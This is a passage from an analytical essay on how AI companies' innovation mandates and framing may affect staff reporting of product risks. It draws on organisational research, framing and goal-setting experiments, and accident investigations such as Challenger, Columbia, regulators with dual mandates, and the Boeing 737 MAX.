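Contradictory rules are one of the causes. An organisation that needs support from outsiders who want different things ends up with conflicting commitments. An AI company might promise caution to regulators and speed to investors. If managers enforced both promises strictly, the conflict would become obvious. Meyer and Rowan expected managers to keep the goals vague instead, leave professionals to sort out the details informally, and make inspection ceremonial. In their example, hospitals aim to treat patients, which is easier than curing them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Similarly, an AI company could count the risk reviews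 it completes and collect no figures on the harm they prevent.

This could apply to an innovation mandate in two ways. If the company wrote the mandate mainly for investors or ministers, engineers may work as before. If the risk process is ceremonial, staff may file as many reports as ever while launches go ahead regardless. The incentive model instead predicts that staff look for fewer faults and so find fewer. To tell a ceremonial risk process from this incentive effect, an investigator would need to compare the number of reports with the number of launches that changed because of them.

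Staff can address a risk without reporting it. According to Meyer and Rowan, committed staff often keep things running through informal coordination, while formal evaluation can damage morale by casting doubt on colleagues' competence and good faith. If the tester asks an engineer to correct the weight conversion and the engineer does so that afternoon, parents get the right dose even though no one files a report.

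Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly in organisations whose output is hard to judge. They contrasted schools with carmakers, because customers and governments can inspect each car. A wrong dose of medicine is also fairly easy to check, but a company could manage a small chance of catastrophe badly for years without visible consequences. Decoupling therefore seems more likely under the frontier safety frameworks than in ordinary product review.

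Company rules on employees' use of AI tools suggest how wide such a gap can be. Fortune (2026) reported a survey in which 78% of executives wanted to discipline staff for using unapproved tools, yet only 21% of workers said they had ever been warned about AI policy. Of those executives, 62% privately conceded that the risk of unapproved use was overstated compared with the risk of not using AI at all.

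### Labelling AI as an opportunity or a threat

An innovation mandate also frames the situation for staff. Dutton and Jackson argued in 1987 that it matters whether managers label an issue a threat or an opportunity. Their scheme has become the most widely used way of categorising the strategic issues organisations face, according to the literature review *Strategic Issues*. In the definitions quoted in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006), a threat is a negative situation in which loss is likely and one has little control, while an opportunity is a positive situation in which gain is likely and one has a fair amount of control.

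According to Gooding's (1989) summary in *Structuring Strategic Problems*, Dutton and Jackson expected the label to affect communication, who takes part in the decision, and the size and direction of the response. They also expected managers to interpret later information to fit the label, and to assume that any missing information fits it too. A reviewer who thinks of the pharmacy assistant as an opportunity might treat four bad answers as temporary early problems and assume that the untested features work well. Pashiardis pointed out that the theory applies only if the people who choose the label are trusted and influential. A chief executive who signs the principles would often meet this condition.

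Gooding recounted a 1982 study by Meyer of how hospital administrators responded to a doctors' strike. One administrator saw the strike as a crisis and tried to wait it out, and the hospital lost a lot of money. Another called it a "good experiment" and quickly changed how the hospital worked, and that hospital made a profit. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, though, and an administrator whose hospital could adapt easily had good reason to be optimistic.

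It is harder to predict whether an opportunity label would make people bolder or more careful, because two well-known theories disagree. Under prospect theory, people take more risks when they face a loss and fewer when they expect a gain. Under the threat-rigidity hypothesis, people who feel threatened fall back on familiar routines and consider less information. George and colleagues tried to reconcile the two with a model in which managers who fear losing resources depart from accepted practice, while those who fear losing control stick to it.

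If they are right, two common types of pro-innovation framing could have different effects. A sentence about losing the market to rivals describes a loss of resources, and might encourage an executive to skip an industry-standard review. A sentence about benefits to customers describes a gain, and might make the same executive reluctant to endanger that gain with a bad launch. But executives who take the second sentence as a sign that they are in control may become bolder. Executives who are unsure which label fits may respond to one with symbolic action and to the other with practical action, in which case the labels themselves would produce decoupling.

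Outside the laboratory, the evidence is stronger for threats than for opportunities. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber, 2001) found that threats affected organisations' actions as earlier work had predicted, but opportunities did not. This casts some doubt on the idea that cheerful language about AI changes decisions by itself. The threat research also has weaknesses. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025), a review of the threat-rigidity literature, concluded that researchers had often strayed from the theory's assumptions and core arguments.

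An issue's label also seems to be related to who gets involved. Ashmos, Duchon and Bodensteiner, in *Linking Issue Labels And Managerial Actions*, studied 21 defence contractors and found that top executives took part significantly less in issues labelled crises than in those labelled opportunities. Dutton (1986), in *The Processing of Crisis and Non-Crisis Strategic Issues*, found preliminary evidence in a single organisation that crises attracted more resources and more centralised authority. Both findings could be true if a few executives take over a crisis and the rest withdraw. A tester who calls a fault a crisis might then get a faster response, but from fewer senior people.

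Separate teams might be able to hold different views of the same technology. *Change in the Presence of Residual Fit* describes a newspaper organisation's response to digital publishing and suggests that a firm can see a change as both a threat and an opportunity if it sets up separate units. The incentive model led to similar advice about dividing jobs, but for a different reason.

### Why a friendlier governance team might hear more

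A governance team can only apply its threshold to projects it knows about, and staff who see the team as a barrier may not report theirs. Imagine 100 projects, each with a serious fault. A strict team learns of 50 and gets 80% of those faults fixed, for a total of 40. A friendlier team learns of 90 and gets only 60% fixed, for a total of 54. The friendlier team does better as long as it fixes more than about 44% of the faults it sees.

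The team may also hear about risks earlier, when repairs are cheaper. If correcting the pharmacy assistant at the design stage costs $200,000 instead of $2 million, the threshold for acting falls from 2% to 0.2%. Even if the team also counts some lost benefit, it could then act on smaller risks than a strict team that first sees each product a week before launch.

Some evidence suggests that employees hide their use of AI tools from restrictive employers. Digital Today reported on a survey for PagerDuty, a software company, in which one-third of respondents who used AI for work said they would deliberately not tell a manager. About 30% said they hid it because the rules were too restrictive or because they worried about colleagues' reactions, but the figure does not separate these two reasons. Another 29% said that unclear rules made them reluctant to disclose it. *Majority of office workers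 use AI at work despite policies*, published by Technology Decisions, describes what appears to be the same survey, which covered 1,250 office workers in non-technology roles at large companies in four countries.

A lack of rules may explain as much secret AI use as strict rules do. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports on a May 2026 survey of 1,020 workers, in which 76% used AI tools they had found themselves and 41% said their employer had given them no tools, training or guidance. Workers may also hide their AI use because they fear losing their jobs. Among the secret users described by Fortune (2024), 43% said their company did not encourage AI at work, and 44% were afraid that the technology would take their job. A friendlier reviewer would do little to ease the fear of job loss, and an innovation mandate might make it worse.

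These surveys cover people who use AI tools. An office worker with a private chatbot account is in a different position from an engineer who knows about a fault in a product. None of the surveys compares strict reviewers with lenient ones.

A governance team could become easier to approach without raising its threshold for reporting. It could reply within two days, help engineers with repairs and explain its decisions, which would all make reporting less burdensome for the person who does it. The team could do this without asking testers to weigh a fault against $8 million of lost benefit before they report it.

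## Experiments on framing, silence and ignored warnings

The experiments that come closest to a randomised test of an innovation mandate concern gains and losses, penalties, goals, and messages about safety.

### Describing the same choice as a gain or a loss

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave students in the US and Canada a questionnaire about a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so that either 400 people would die for certain or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only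 22% of them chose the certain option.

The result has held up well. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a large 2014 project that found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly big for psychology. One objection was that the original wording, "200 people will be saved", leaves readers to work out that 400 will die. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, tested this on 1,697 people and found that mismatched descriptions explain part of the effect, but some of it remained among the 477 participants whose options had complete descriptions.

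The students who read about gains were the more cautious group, so innovation wording doesn't necessarily make people bolder. Their caution fits the earlier prediction that executives would be more careful after reading about benefits to customers than after reading about losing to rivals.

That prediction depends on the executive's reference point. Under prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman used to explain their results, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to this point, and it can move. Their example is someone at a racetrack who has lost $140 before the last race. A $10 bet at 15 to 1 now offers a chance to break even, so the person may take it even though it would normally seem foolish. Similarly, an executive whose reference point is the planned launch date will see a delay as a certain loss and launching as a gamble that might avoid it. An announced date could have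 this effect whether or not the company's principles mention innovation.

In prospect theory, people also give small probabilities too much weight. Suppose that delaying the pharmacy assistant costs $2 million for certain, and launching it carries a 2% chance of losing $100 million, so the expected loss is the same. If the larger loss feels 40 times as bad as the smaller one, and the executive weighs the 2% chance correctly, launching feels only 0.8 times as bad as delaying. If the executive treats the 2% chance as 5%, launching feels twice as bad, and the company delays. The disease problem used chances of one in three and two in three, so it is a poor guide to how people handle unlikely faults.

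Another of the 1981 experiments may be more useful to people who design review processes. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices between gambles together. Most people considered each choice separately, and 73% chose a pair of gambles that was strictly worse than a pair only 3% chose. When 86 other people saw the gambles already combined, all of them chose the better pair. A reviewer who defers one small fault a week for twelve weeks might likewise never ask whether the product is fit to launch with all twelve faults.

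Gain and loss wording seems to affect honesty less than it affects gambling. Several earlier studies had found that people cheat more to avoid a loss than to win the same amount. Zeif and Yechiam (2025), in *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating*, tested this in seven studies with 3,803 online workers. In the simplest version, participants generated random numbers on their computer's calculator and were paid according to the numbers they reported. Half read that the numbers would add to their pay, and half that the numbers would reduce it. People did cheat, but the overall difference between the two wordings was 0.004 standard deviations, which is practically zero. The stakes were small, and a person who would not invent a number might still leave a fault out of a report. Even so, the studies don't support the idea that talk of losing to rivals makes staff less truthful.

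Managers may also respond more readily to the language of threat than to the language of opportunity. For *Discerning Threats and Opportunities*, Jackson and Dutton (1988) surveyed managers to learn which features they associated with threats and with opportunities, then ran an experiment that varied those features in descriptions of business issues. The managers were more sensitive to signs of threat than to signs of opportunity. If that applies to governance principles, a paragraph about the benefits of AI would have to be quite persuasive to stop a reviewer from seeing a doubled dose as a threat.

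### When a penalty turns ethics into arithmetic

Staff applying a benefit test are meant to treat a risk as one side of a calculation. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, studied how a rule can encourage this way of thinking. Their participants played managers deciding whether to honour an industry agreement to cut pollution. Some faced weak inspections and fines for breaking it, and others faced none. In two studies, participants facing weak penalties cooperated less than those facing none.

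The second study suggested why. Participants were more likely to see the choice as a business decision when there was a penalty, and as an ethical decision when there was none. Tenbrunsel and Messick proposed that sanctions work in two steps. A sanction signals what kind of decision people are making, and that determines what they think about, including whether they consider the size of the penalty at all. Someone who sees an ethical decision may keep the agreement without checking the fine, while someone who sees a business decision compares the fine with the cost of compliance, so a small fine doesn't deter them. A third study supported the second step.

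For a company with an AI product, the finding suggests that a weak penalty for unreported faults could be worse than none. Suppose a tester loses $200 of an annual bonus for failing to record a known fault. A tester who previously felt obliged to record it may now weigh the $200 against annoying a manager a week before launch. A benefit test could prompt the same comparison, but this is an extrapolation, because Tenbrunsel and Messick varied penalties, not the description of benefits. Their participants also decided whether to cause harm themselves, whereas a tester decides whether to report it.

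Describing the good a company does might instead make employees more honest with it. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) reports a baseline study in which full-time US workers were less inclined to say they would lie to a socially responsible employer. The workers seemed to feel worse about behaving badly towards such a company. Stated intentions are weak evidence of behaviour, but the study is a reason to separate two kinds of pro-innovation framing. "Our tools help sick children" might strengthen a tester's sense of obligation, while "the benefits must outweigh the risks" requires the tester to weigh one against the other.

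### Goals and false reports

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested whether goals lead people to misreport their own work. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make as many words as possible from seven letters. About a third were told only to do their best. A second group had a goal of nine words per round, which a pilot study had shown to be hard. A third group had the same goal and was offered $2 each time they reached it.

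The students then checked their own answers with a dictionary while the experimenters were out of the room, and put their workbooks and their claims in separate sealed boxes. They did not know that a unique set of letters allowed the experimenters to match the two. Of the students told to do their best, 10.5% claimed at least once to have made nine words when they had not. The figure was 22.7% for students with a goal and 30.2% for those with a goal and money. Carelessness does not explain the difference, because careless students would have understated their results about as often as they overstated them, and the students with goals mostly overstated theirs.

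Students were most likely to make a false claim when they had nearly succeeded. In rounds where they had exactly eight valid words, they made a false claim 15% of the time with no goal, 34% with a goal and 48% with a goal and money. A product team that has passed 19 of its 20 release checks may therefore need closer watching than a team that has passed ten. Schweitzer and colleagues similarly advised managers to be especially vigilant when employees are close to a goal or a deadline.

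The students with an unpaid goal are the best comparison for staff who read a mandate with no bonus attached, but the evidence about them is the weaker part of the study. The difference between 22.7% and 10.5% was only narrowly statistically significant, and only because the experimenters used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have put the probability of seeing a gap that large by chance at about 10%. The paid and unpaid groups also did not differ significantly from each other.

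A bigger difficulty is that a governance principle such as "bring useful AI to customers as fast as you can" sets no specific target. It is closer to the instruction to do your best, which produced the fewest false claims. The nine-word target is more like a fixed launch date, such as 14 June. If the experiment is a guide, an investigator who finds misreporting before a launch should suspect the deadline as a cause before suspecting the principles, although leaders who write bold principles may also set ambitious deadlines.

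In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) used this experiment, others like it and business cases to argue that managers prescribe goals far too freely. One case was the Ford Pinto, which Ford wanted to have on sale by 1970, weighing under 2,000 pounds and priced under $2,000. In their account, managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had carried out. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists who developed goal-setting theory, replied the same year that their critics relied on anecdotes and had abandoned good scholarship. Locke and Latham's 1990 review had covered nearly 400 studies, most of which examined the benefits of specific and challenging goals.

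In their rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), the critics repeated that goals, like a strong medicine, have real benefits and systematic side effects. The two sides disagreed less about the facts than the titles suggest. Hundreds of experiments on how much people produce cannot show that goals are harmless, because few of them checked whether people reported their output truthfully. Ford developed the Pinto under a deadline and a price limit while facing a strong competitor, so that case cannot isolate the effect of a goal.

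Later work has tried to identify which goals lead to unethical behaviour. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* found more of it after a run of demanding goals, apparently because each one reduces people's self-control. A developer that releases a new model every few weeks might set its staff such a run. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, compared goals for results with goals for learning, and found that learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance. An AI company could apply this by asking a team to find out how the pharmacy assistant fails with children's weights, and having someone else set the launch date.

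### Near misses and messages about safety

Suppose that during a trial of the pharmacy assistant, a pharmacist happens to look over a parent's shoulder and notices a doubled dose in time. One reviewer might conclude that the system is dangerous, and another that pharmacists catch its mistakes. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and their colleagues have found that people tend to take the second view of such near misses, in which only luck prevents a failure, and count them as successes.

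In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces an abstract describing experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. People who interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger afterwards and made riskier decisions, while people who interpreted it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. The facts of the event can be the same in both cases, so the difference comes from framing, and testers have to interpret this same kind of evidence.

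Organisations with a strong interest in safety make the same mistake. Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen studied the records of 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to Newswise, they found that airlines were failing to learn from the less obvious near misses, even though crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of flights. Georgetown University quoted the researchers as blaming success, which leads decision-makers to settle into routines and search less for improvements.

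The most relevant experiments on the effect of wording come from the same group. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies with MBA students and with NASA managers and contractors. Participants who received subtle messages promoting accountability, the significance of the project or an aversion to risk examined near misses more critically than those who received no such message. A few words from an organisation seemed to alter how professionals judged a technical problem, unlike in the experiment with the software engineers' code of ethics.

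In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, Dillon, Tinsley and their colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, in a database of anomaly reports from NASA's uncrewed missions. Staff reported more near misses when the organisation put more emphasis on safety and when the project's stakes were higher, and the two factors reinforced each other. Follow-up experiments confirmed that each factor separately made people better at telling a near miss from a success.

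The database is unusually valuable because it contains real reports by engineers, but a period when an organisation emphasises safety differs from other periods in more than its messages. Managers may also have had more money for inspections, or have been thinking about a recent failure. The experiments avoid this problem but are less realistic. Together, the database and the experiments are good evidence that safety messages raise reporting, though there is some reason to doubt the effect of the "subtle" ones. The 2014 replication project *Investigating Variation in Replicability* repeated 13 well-known psychology experiments, and the two that failed outright both tested whether a brief exposure, to a flag or to money, shifted people's opinions.

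None of this establishes that an innovation mandate lowers reporting. The researchers compared messages about safety with the absence of such messages, and a company can add a call for speed without deleting anything about safety. People also looked harder at near misses when they thought the project was important, so a mandate that describes an AI product as vital to patients could make a tester more careful. The mandate would do damage if it crowded out the safety message, for example because managers have ten minutes at a weekly meeting and now spend eight of them on adoption figures.

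### Staff who keep quiet and managers who do not listen

Recognising a fault is no use if the person who sees it says nothing. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom recalled feeling unable to raise an important concern with a boss at least once. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen negatively, for instance as a troublemaker. The 85% is the share of people who had ever felt this way in their working lives, not the share of concerns that staff withhold, so someone who kept quiet once in ten years counts the same as someone who does so every week.

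Fear is only part of the explanation. The meta-analysis in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) found that speaking up and staying silent are not simply opposites. Speaking up was more closely related to whether employees believed they could have an impact, and silence to psychological safety, the belief that one can raise a problem without suffering for it. These beliefs correspond fairly well to what the tester privately weighs, the chance of being heeded and the personal consequences of speaking up.

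A promise of no retaliation might therefore help testers who are afraid of seeming obstructive, but not those who believe, because of an innovation mandate, that nobody will stop a launch. However, most of the studies in the meta-analysis measured attitudes and behaviour without changing them, so they cannot show what a new policy would do.

Experiments on software projects come closer to the pharmacy case. Smith, Keil and Depledge tested their model of the reluctance to report failing projects by asking participants to play a member of a troubled project. They varied how much damage the project's failure would do and whether colleagues had behaved wrongly. Both affected whether participants thought that someone ought to report the project's true state. This matters for AI companies' governance principles because they can change how bad a fault seems. If a principle presents early errors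 as a normal part of innovation, a tester may no longer think that anyone ought to report them.

Even when a tester reports a problem, decision-makers may ignore it. Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) coined the term "deaf effect" for cases where a decision-maker ignores or overrules bad news and continues with a failing project. In their experiment, participants took a warning about a software project more seriously when it came from a more credible source. An executive may therefore dismiss a junior tester's report about wrong doses but act on the same report from an official safety reviewer. If so, a company could reduce the deaf effect by giving reviewers more standing, without changing its language about innovation.

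### The missing experiment

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the wording of an AI policy and measured how many risks people report. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by giving product testers and engineers the governance principles of an invented company and asking them to review 40 test conversations from an AI assistant before a launch. Ten of the conversations would contain a fault, some obvious and some doubtful. The researchers would randomly assign each person a version of the principles that included a general call for speed, a benefit test, a competitor clause or a neutral paragraph of the same length.

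The experimenters would record what each participant ignored, deferred or escalated. They should count false alarms as well as missed faults, since wording that halves trivial reports without losing any serious ones would be an improvement. They should also vary the deadline and a short message from the participant's manager, independently of the policy. If a tight deadline cut reporting by 20 percentage points and the policy's call for speed cut it by one, companies would know to change deadlines first.

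The study would need roughly 360 people for each of the two wordings to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reporting from 70% to 60%. Participants would also have to lose something by speaking up, perhaps part of a bonus that depends on launching, because otherwise they wouldn't feel the hesitation that the experiment is supposed to measure.

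## Accident investigations at organisations that had to promote and protect

Accident investigators can follow a real warning from one office to the next and identify the person who stopped it. They cannot change one sentence and hold everything else constant, as experimenters can, but participants in experiments usually have little at stake. Investigators can also question the decision-makers and read their internal messages, and congressional committees can compel testimony and records. Investigators conducted more than 200 formal interviews and examined over 30,000 documents for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a NASA space shuttle. Congressional staff obtained about 600,000 pages from Boeing, its regulator, airlines and others for the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).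 People who study AI companies rarely have such access, and depend mostly on what the companies publish and what employees choose to reveal.

Investigators still miss evidence. According to BloombergQuint's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*, Boeing did not include an important staff survey in the documents it formally handed over, and Congress got it from an individual instead.

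### The night before the Challenger launch

NASA had to keep the space shuttle flying and keep its crews alive. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch because a rubber O-ring failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. All seven people on board died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, reconstructed the decision to launch almost hour by hour.

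NASA reviewed every launch at four levels. Contractors certified their own parts at Level IV, and NASA's project managers reviewed them at Level III. The manager of the whole shuttle programme was at Level II, and a senior official at headquarters was at Level I. The programme's rules required critical problems to be reported to Level II and then to Level I.

On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. On a conference call at 5:45 p.m., they told managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center that the launch should wait. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, took this as a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed looking into.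 A member of the Commission later asked Reinartz whether he had decided "not to escalate this to a Level II item", and he said he had.

At a second conference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching until the O-rings reached 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. On that flight, more hot gas had leaked past a seal than ever before. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said the rule might prevent NASA from launching until April.

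Thiokol's staff left the call for half an hour to confer. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers made the final decision without the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

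Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had moved. In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not do it. Boisjoly had no data to quantify his concern, and a seal had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. The evidence was too weak to prove either that the joint would fail or that it would hold, so the decision depended on which of the two Thiokol had to prove. Nobody had announced a change in the rule, and Lund said he noticed it only several days later.

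At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They warned him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained that the weather at sea was outside NASA's written launch criteria, whereas no criterion covered the temperature of the joints. He therefore considered the O-rings a Level III matter that Level III had resolved. Under these criteria, Aldrich, a senior manager, learned of the risk to the parachutes, but the risk to the seven crew members stayed at Level III, two levels below the top.

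Slower procedures had also failed to alert senior officials to the O-ring problem. Marshall did not classify O-ring damage as an anomaly, so staff never entered it in the anomaly log that Aldrich's office reviewed. Mulloy placed a formal constraint on launches in 1985 because of the seals, then waived it for six launches in a row. Neither Aldrich nor the Level I official knew about the constraint or the waivers.

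In the testimony the Commission published about that night, the managers justified their choices by citing launch criteria and reporting levels, not a general instruction to fly more often. If a document's wording kept the warning from Aldrich, that document was a technical checklist. The Commission did find commercial pressure. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer", although Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

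### How NASA got used to damaged seals

After studying the records of the Challenger disaster for ten years, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had made a terrible mistake without thinking they were doing anything wrong. She attributed the mistake to the "normalization of deviance", in which people in an organisation gradually come to treat departures from their own safety standards as normal. She rejected the common explanation that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

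NASA engineers accepted the risk through official procedure. After a flight, they would find a sign of danger, such as a scorched O-ring, and formally acknowledge it. They reviewed the evidence and recorded their conclusion that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. The amount of damage they had accepted then became the standard for judging the next flight. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers also tried repairs, such as sealing the joints with heat-resistant putty, and these seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Each decision differed only slightly from the one before it, and nobody compared the damage accepted in 1986 with the standard NASA had set in 1977.

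Small steps like these add up quickly. In the pharmacy case, reviewers might accept four wrong doses in 300 test conversations for the first release, then allow each new version to be up to a quarter worse than the last. After six more releases, they could be accepting 15 wrong doses in 300 without any reviewer having approved a large increase.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Punishment may deter a manager who knowingly gambles, or a colleague may stop the gamble by reporting it. Neither helps much if everyone sincerely believes the risk is low. In that case, reviewers would need to compare each decision with the original standard. Boisjoly's testimony supports Vaughan on this point. Even he, the most determined opponent of the launch, had been comfortable with flying despite some O-ring damage, as long as the temperature stayed within the range of earlier flights.

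Vaughan's theory fits the evening before the launch less well. The engineers said that the cold was outside their experience and explicitly advised against launching, but their managers overruled them. Vaughan also blamed the way knowledge was scattered among secretive groups within NASA, which helps explain why Aldrich never heard of the dispute. The Commission similarly criticised Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally.

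If Vaughan is right, an innovation mandate could make each small acceptance of risk a little easier. After several years, reviewers would be applying a much weaker standard without needing to refer to the mandate, so examining a single launch decision may not reveal the mandate's effect.

### Three requests for pictures of Columbia

In January 2003, 82 seconds after the launch of the shuttle Columbia, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. *Decision-making during the flight*, a section of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, describes how engineers tried to get the military to photograph the wing while the shuttle was in orbit.

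Three requests for outside help reached NASA managers by different routes. The day after launch, analysts who had seen the foam strike on film asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager. On the sixth day of the flight, a manager at a contractor asked Lambert Austin, another NASA manager. That afternoon Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, emailed his superiors in the engineering department to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. Because Rocha's request came through engineering, shuttle managers regarded it as something the engineers would like to have rather than an urgent need of the mission.

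Hale and Austin contacted the military, which began planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then asked several managers whether there was a "requirement" for the pictures. None knew of one. Ham did not ask the team analysing the damage. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

The engineers had asked only for better information, not for anyone to stop the flight. Ham was concerned that turning the shuttle to photograph the wing would interrupt scientific experiments, and she thought nothing could be done about any damage. The Board found no evidence that anyone had tried to learn how good the pictures would be or what they would cost.

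An earlier decision to accept the risk had made this warning harder to act on. Foam had also come off during a flight three months before, and officials at the next readiness review had classified it as an "accepted risk". Anyone who now called the foam dangerous had to contradict a formal decision that many of the same people had helped make. NASA's rules also required staff to resolve serious problems before the next flight, so a new finding could have delayed that flight and the part of the International Space Station it was due to carry, which NASA's managers badly wanted. Ham wrote in an email that the reasoning behind the earlier decision "was lousy then and still is". The Board inferred that she was already thinking about the next launch.

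Ham's email does not fit either explanation of Challenger neatly. She did not simply take the old standard for granted, as she would have if she had come to see foam strikes as normal. But she also kept asking colleagues whether foam could endanger a shuttle, and she would have had little reason to ask if she had been knowingly gambling.

### Regulators that had to promote an industry

Unlike NASA, regulators supervise other people's products. But American lawmakers have several times told a regulator to help an industry grow as well as supervise it. Federal officials now have a similar dual role with AI, because they must both speed up its use and manage its risks.

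From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and license reactors. Its critics, including some of its own scientists, argued that it dismissed doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its development work to a separate agency. Five years later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new regulator, which had inherited staff and practices from its predecessor.

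The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a legal duty to promote civil aviation as well as to keep it safe. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people, Congress removed the word "promoting" from that duty and made safety and security the highest priority, but kept a duty to encourage and develop civil aeronautics. The case is unusually useful because lawmakers changed the wording of the mandate while the agency, its staff and the industry stayed largely the same.

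The effect of the change is hard to judge. American aviation became much safer over the next two decades, but airlines also adopted better equipment and training, which would have helped whatever the law required. In 2020 the House Transportation Committee still described a regulator under the influence of the companies it supervised. FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, many respondents thought that their senior leaders were "overly concerned with achieving the business-oriented outcomes of industry stakeholders", and 49% believed that safety concerns would not be addressed. Removing a word from the law was evidently not enough to end this attitude, although nobody knows how the same staff would have answered in 1995.

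The Minerals Management Service leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's royalties and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. A presidential commission blamed the conflict between raising revenue and enforcing safety, and also found that the agency lacked the money and expertise to keep up with drilling in deeper water. The government split the agency into separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue. A few years without a major blowout would not prove that the split worked, because such blowouts are rare and new drilling rules arrived at about the same time. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the new safety bureau's reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its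 oversight.

In all three cases, separating promotion from protection removed an obvious reason to go easy on the industry but did not by itself give the regulator more expertise or independence. The regulator still relied on the companies for information as much as before, and at the FAA this reliance was formal.

### Boeing employees who certified safety for the regulator

The FAA lets some Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, check that aircraft designs meet its rules. Boeing pays them, but in this work they are supposed to represent the FAA. A responsible AI practitioner has a similar double duty but usually has no regulator to report to.

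Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. In 2016, an authorized representative had raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and faulty sensor data. According to the House Transportation Committee, colleagues dismissed those concerns or failed to investigate them thoroughly, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

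Boeing also did not label the MCAS software safety-critical, a classification that would have drawn more scrutiny from the FAA. In 2013 a representative had agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, partly to avoid stricter certification requirements. As with Challenger's O-rings, the category staff chose early on determined who later examined the problem.

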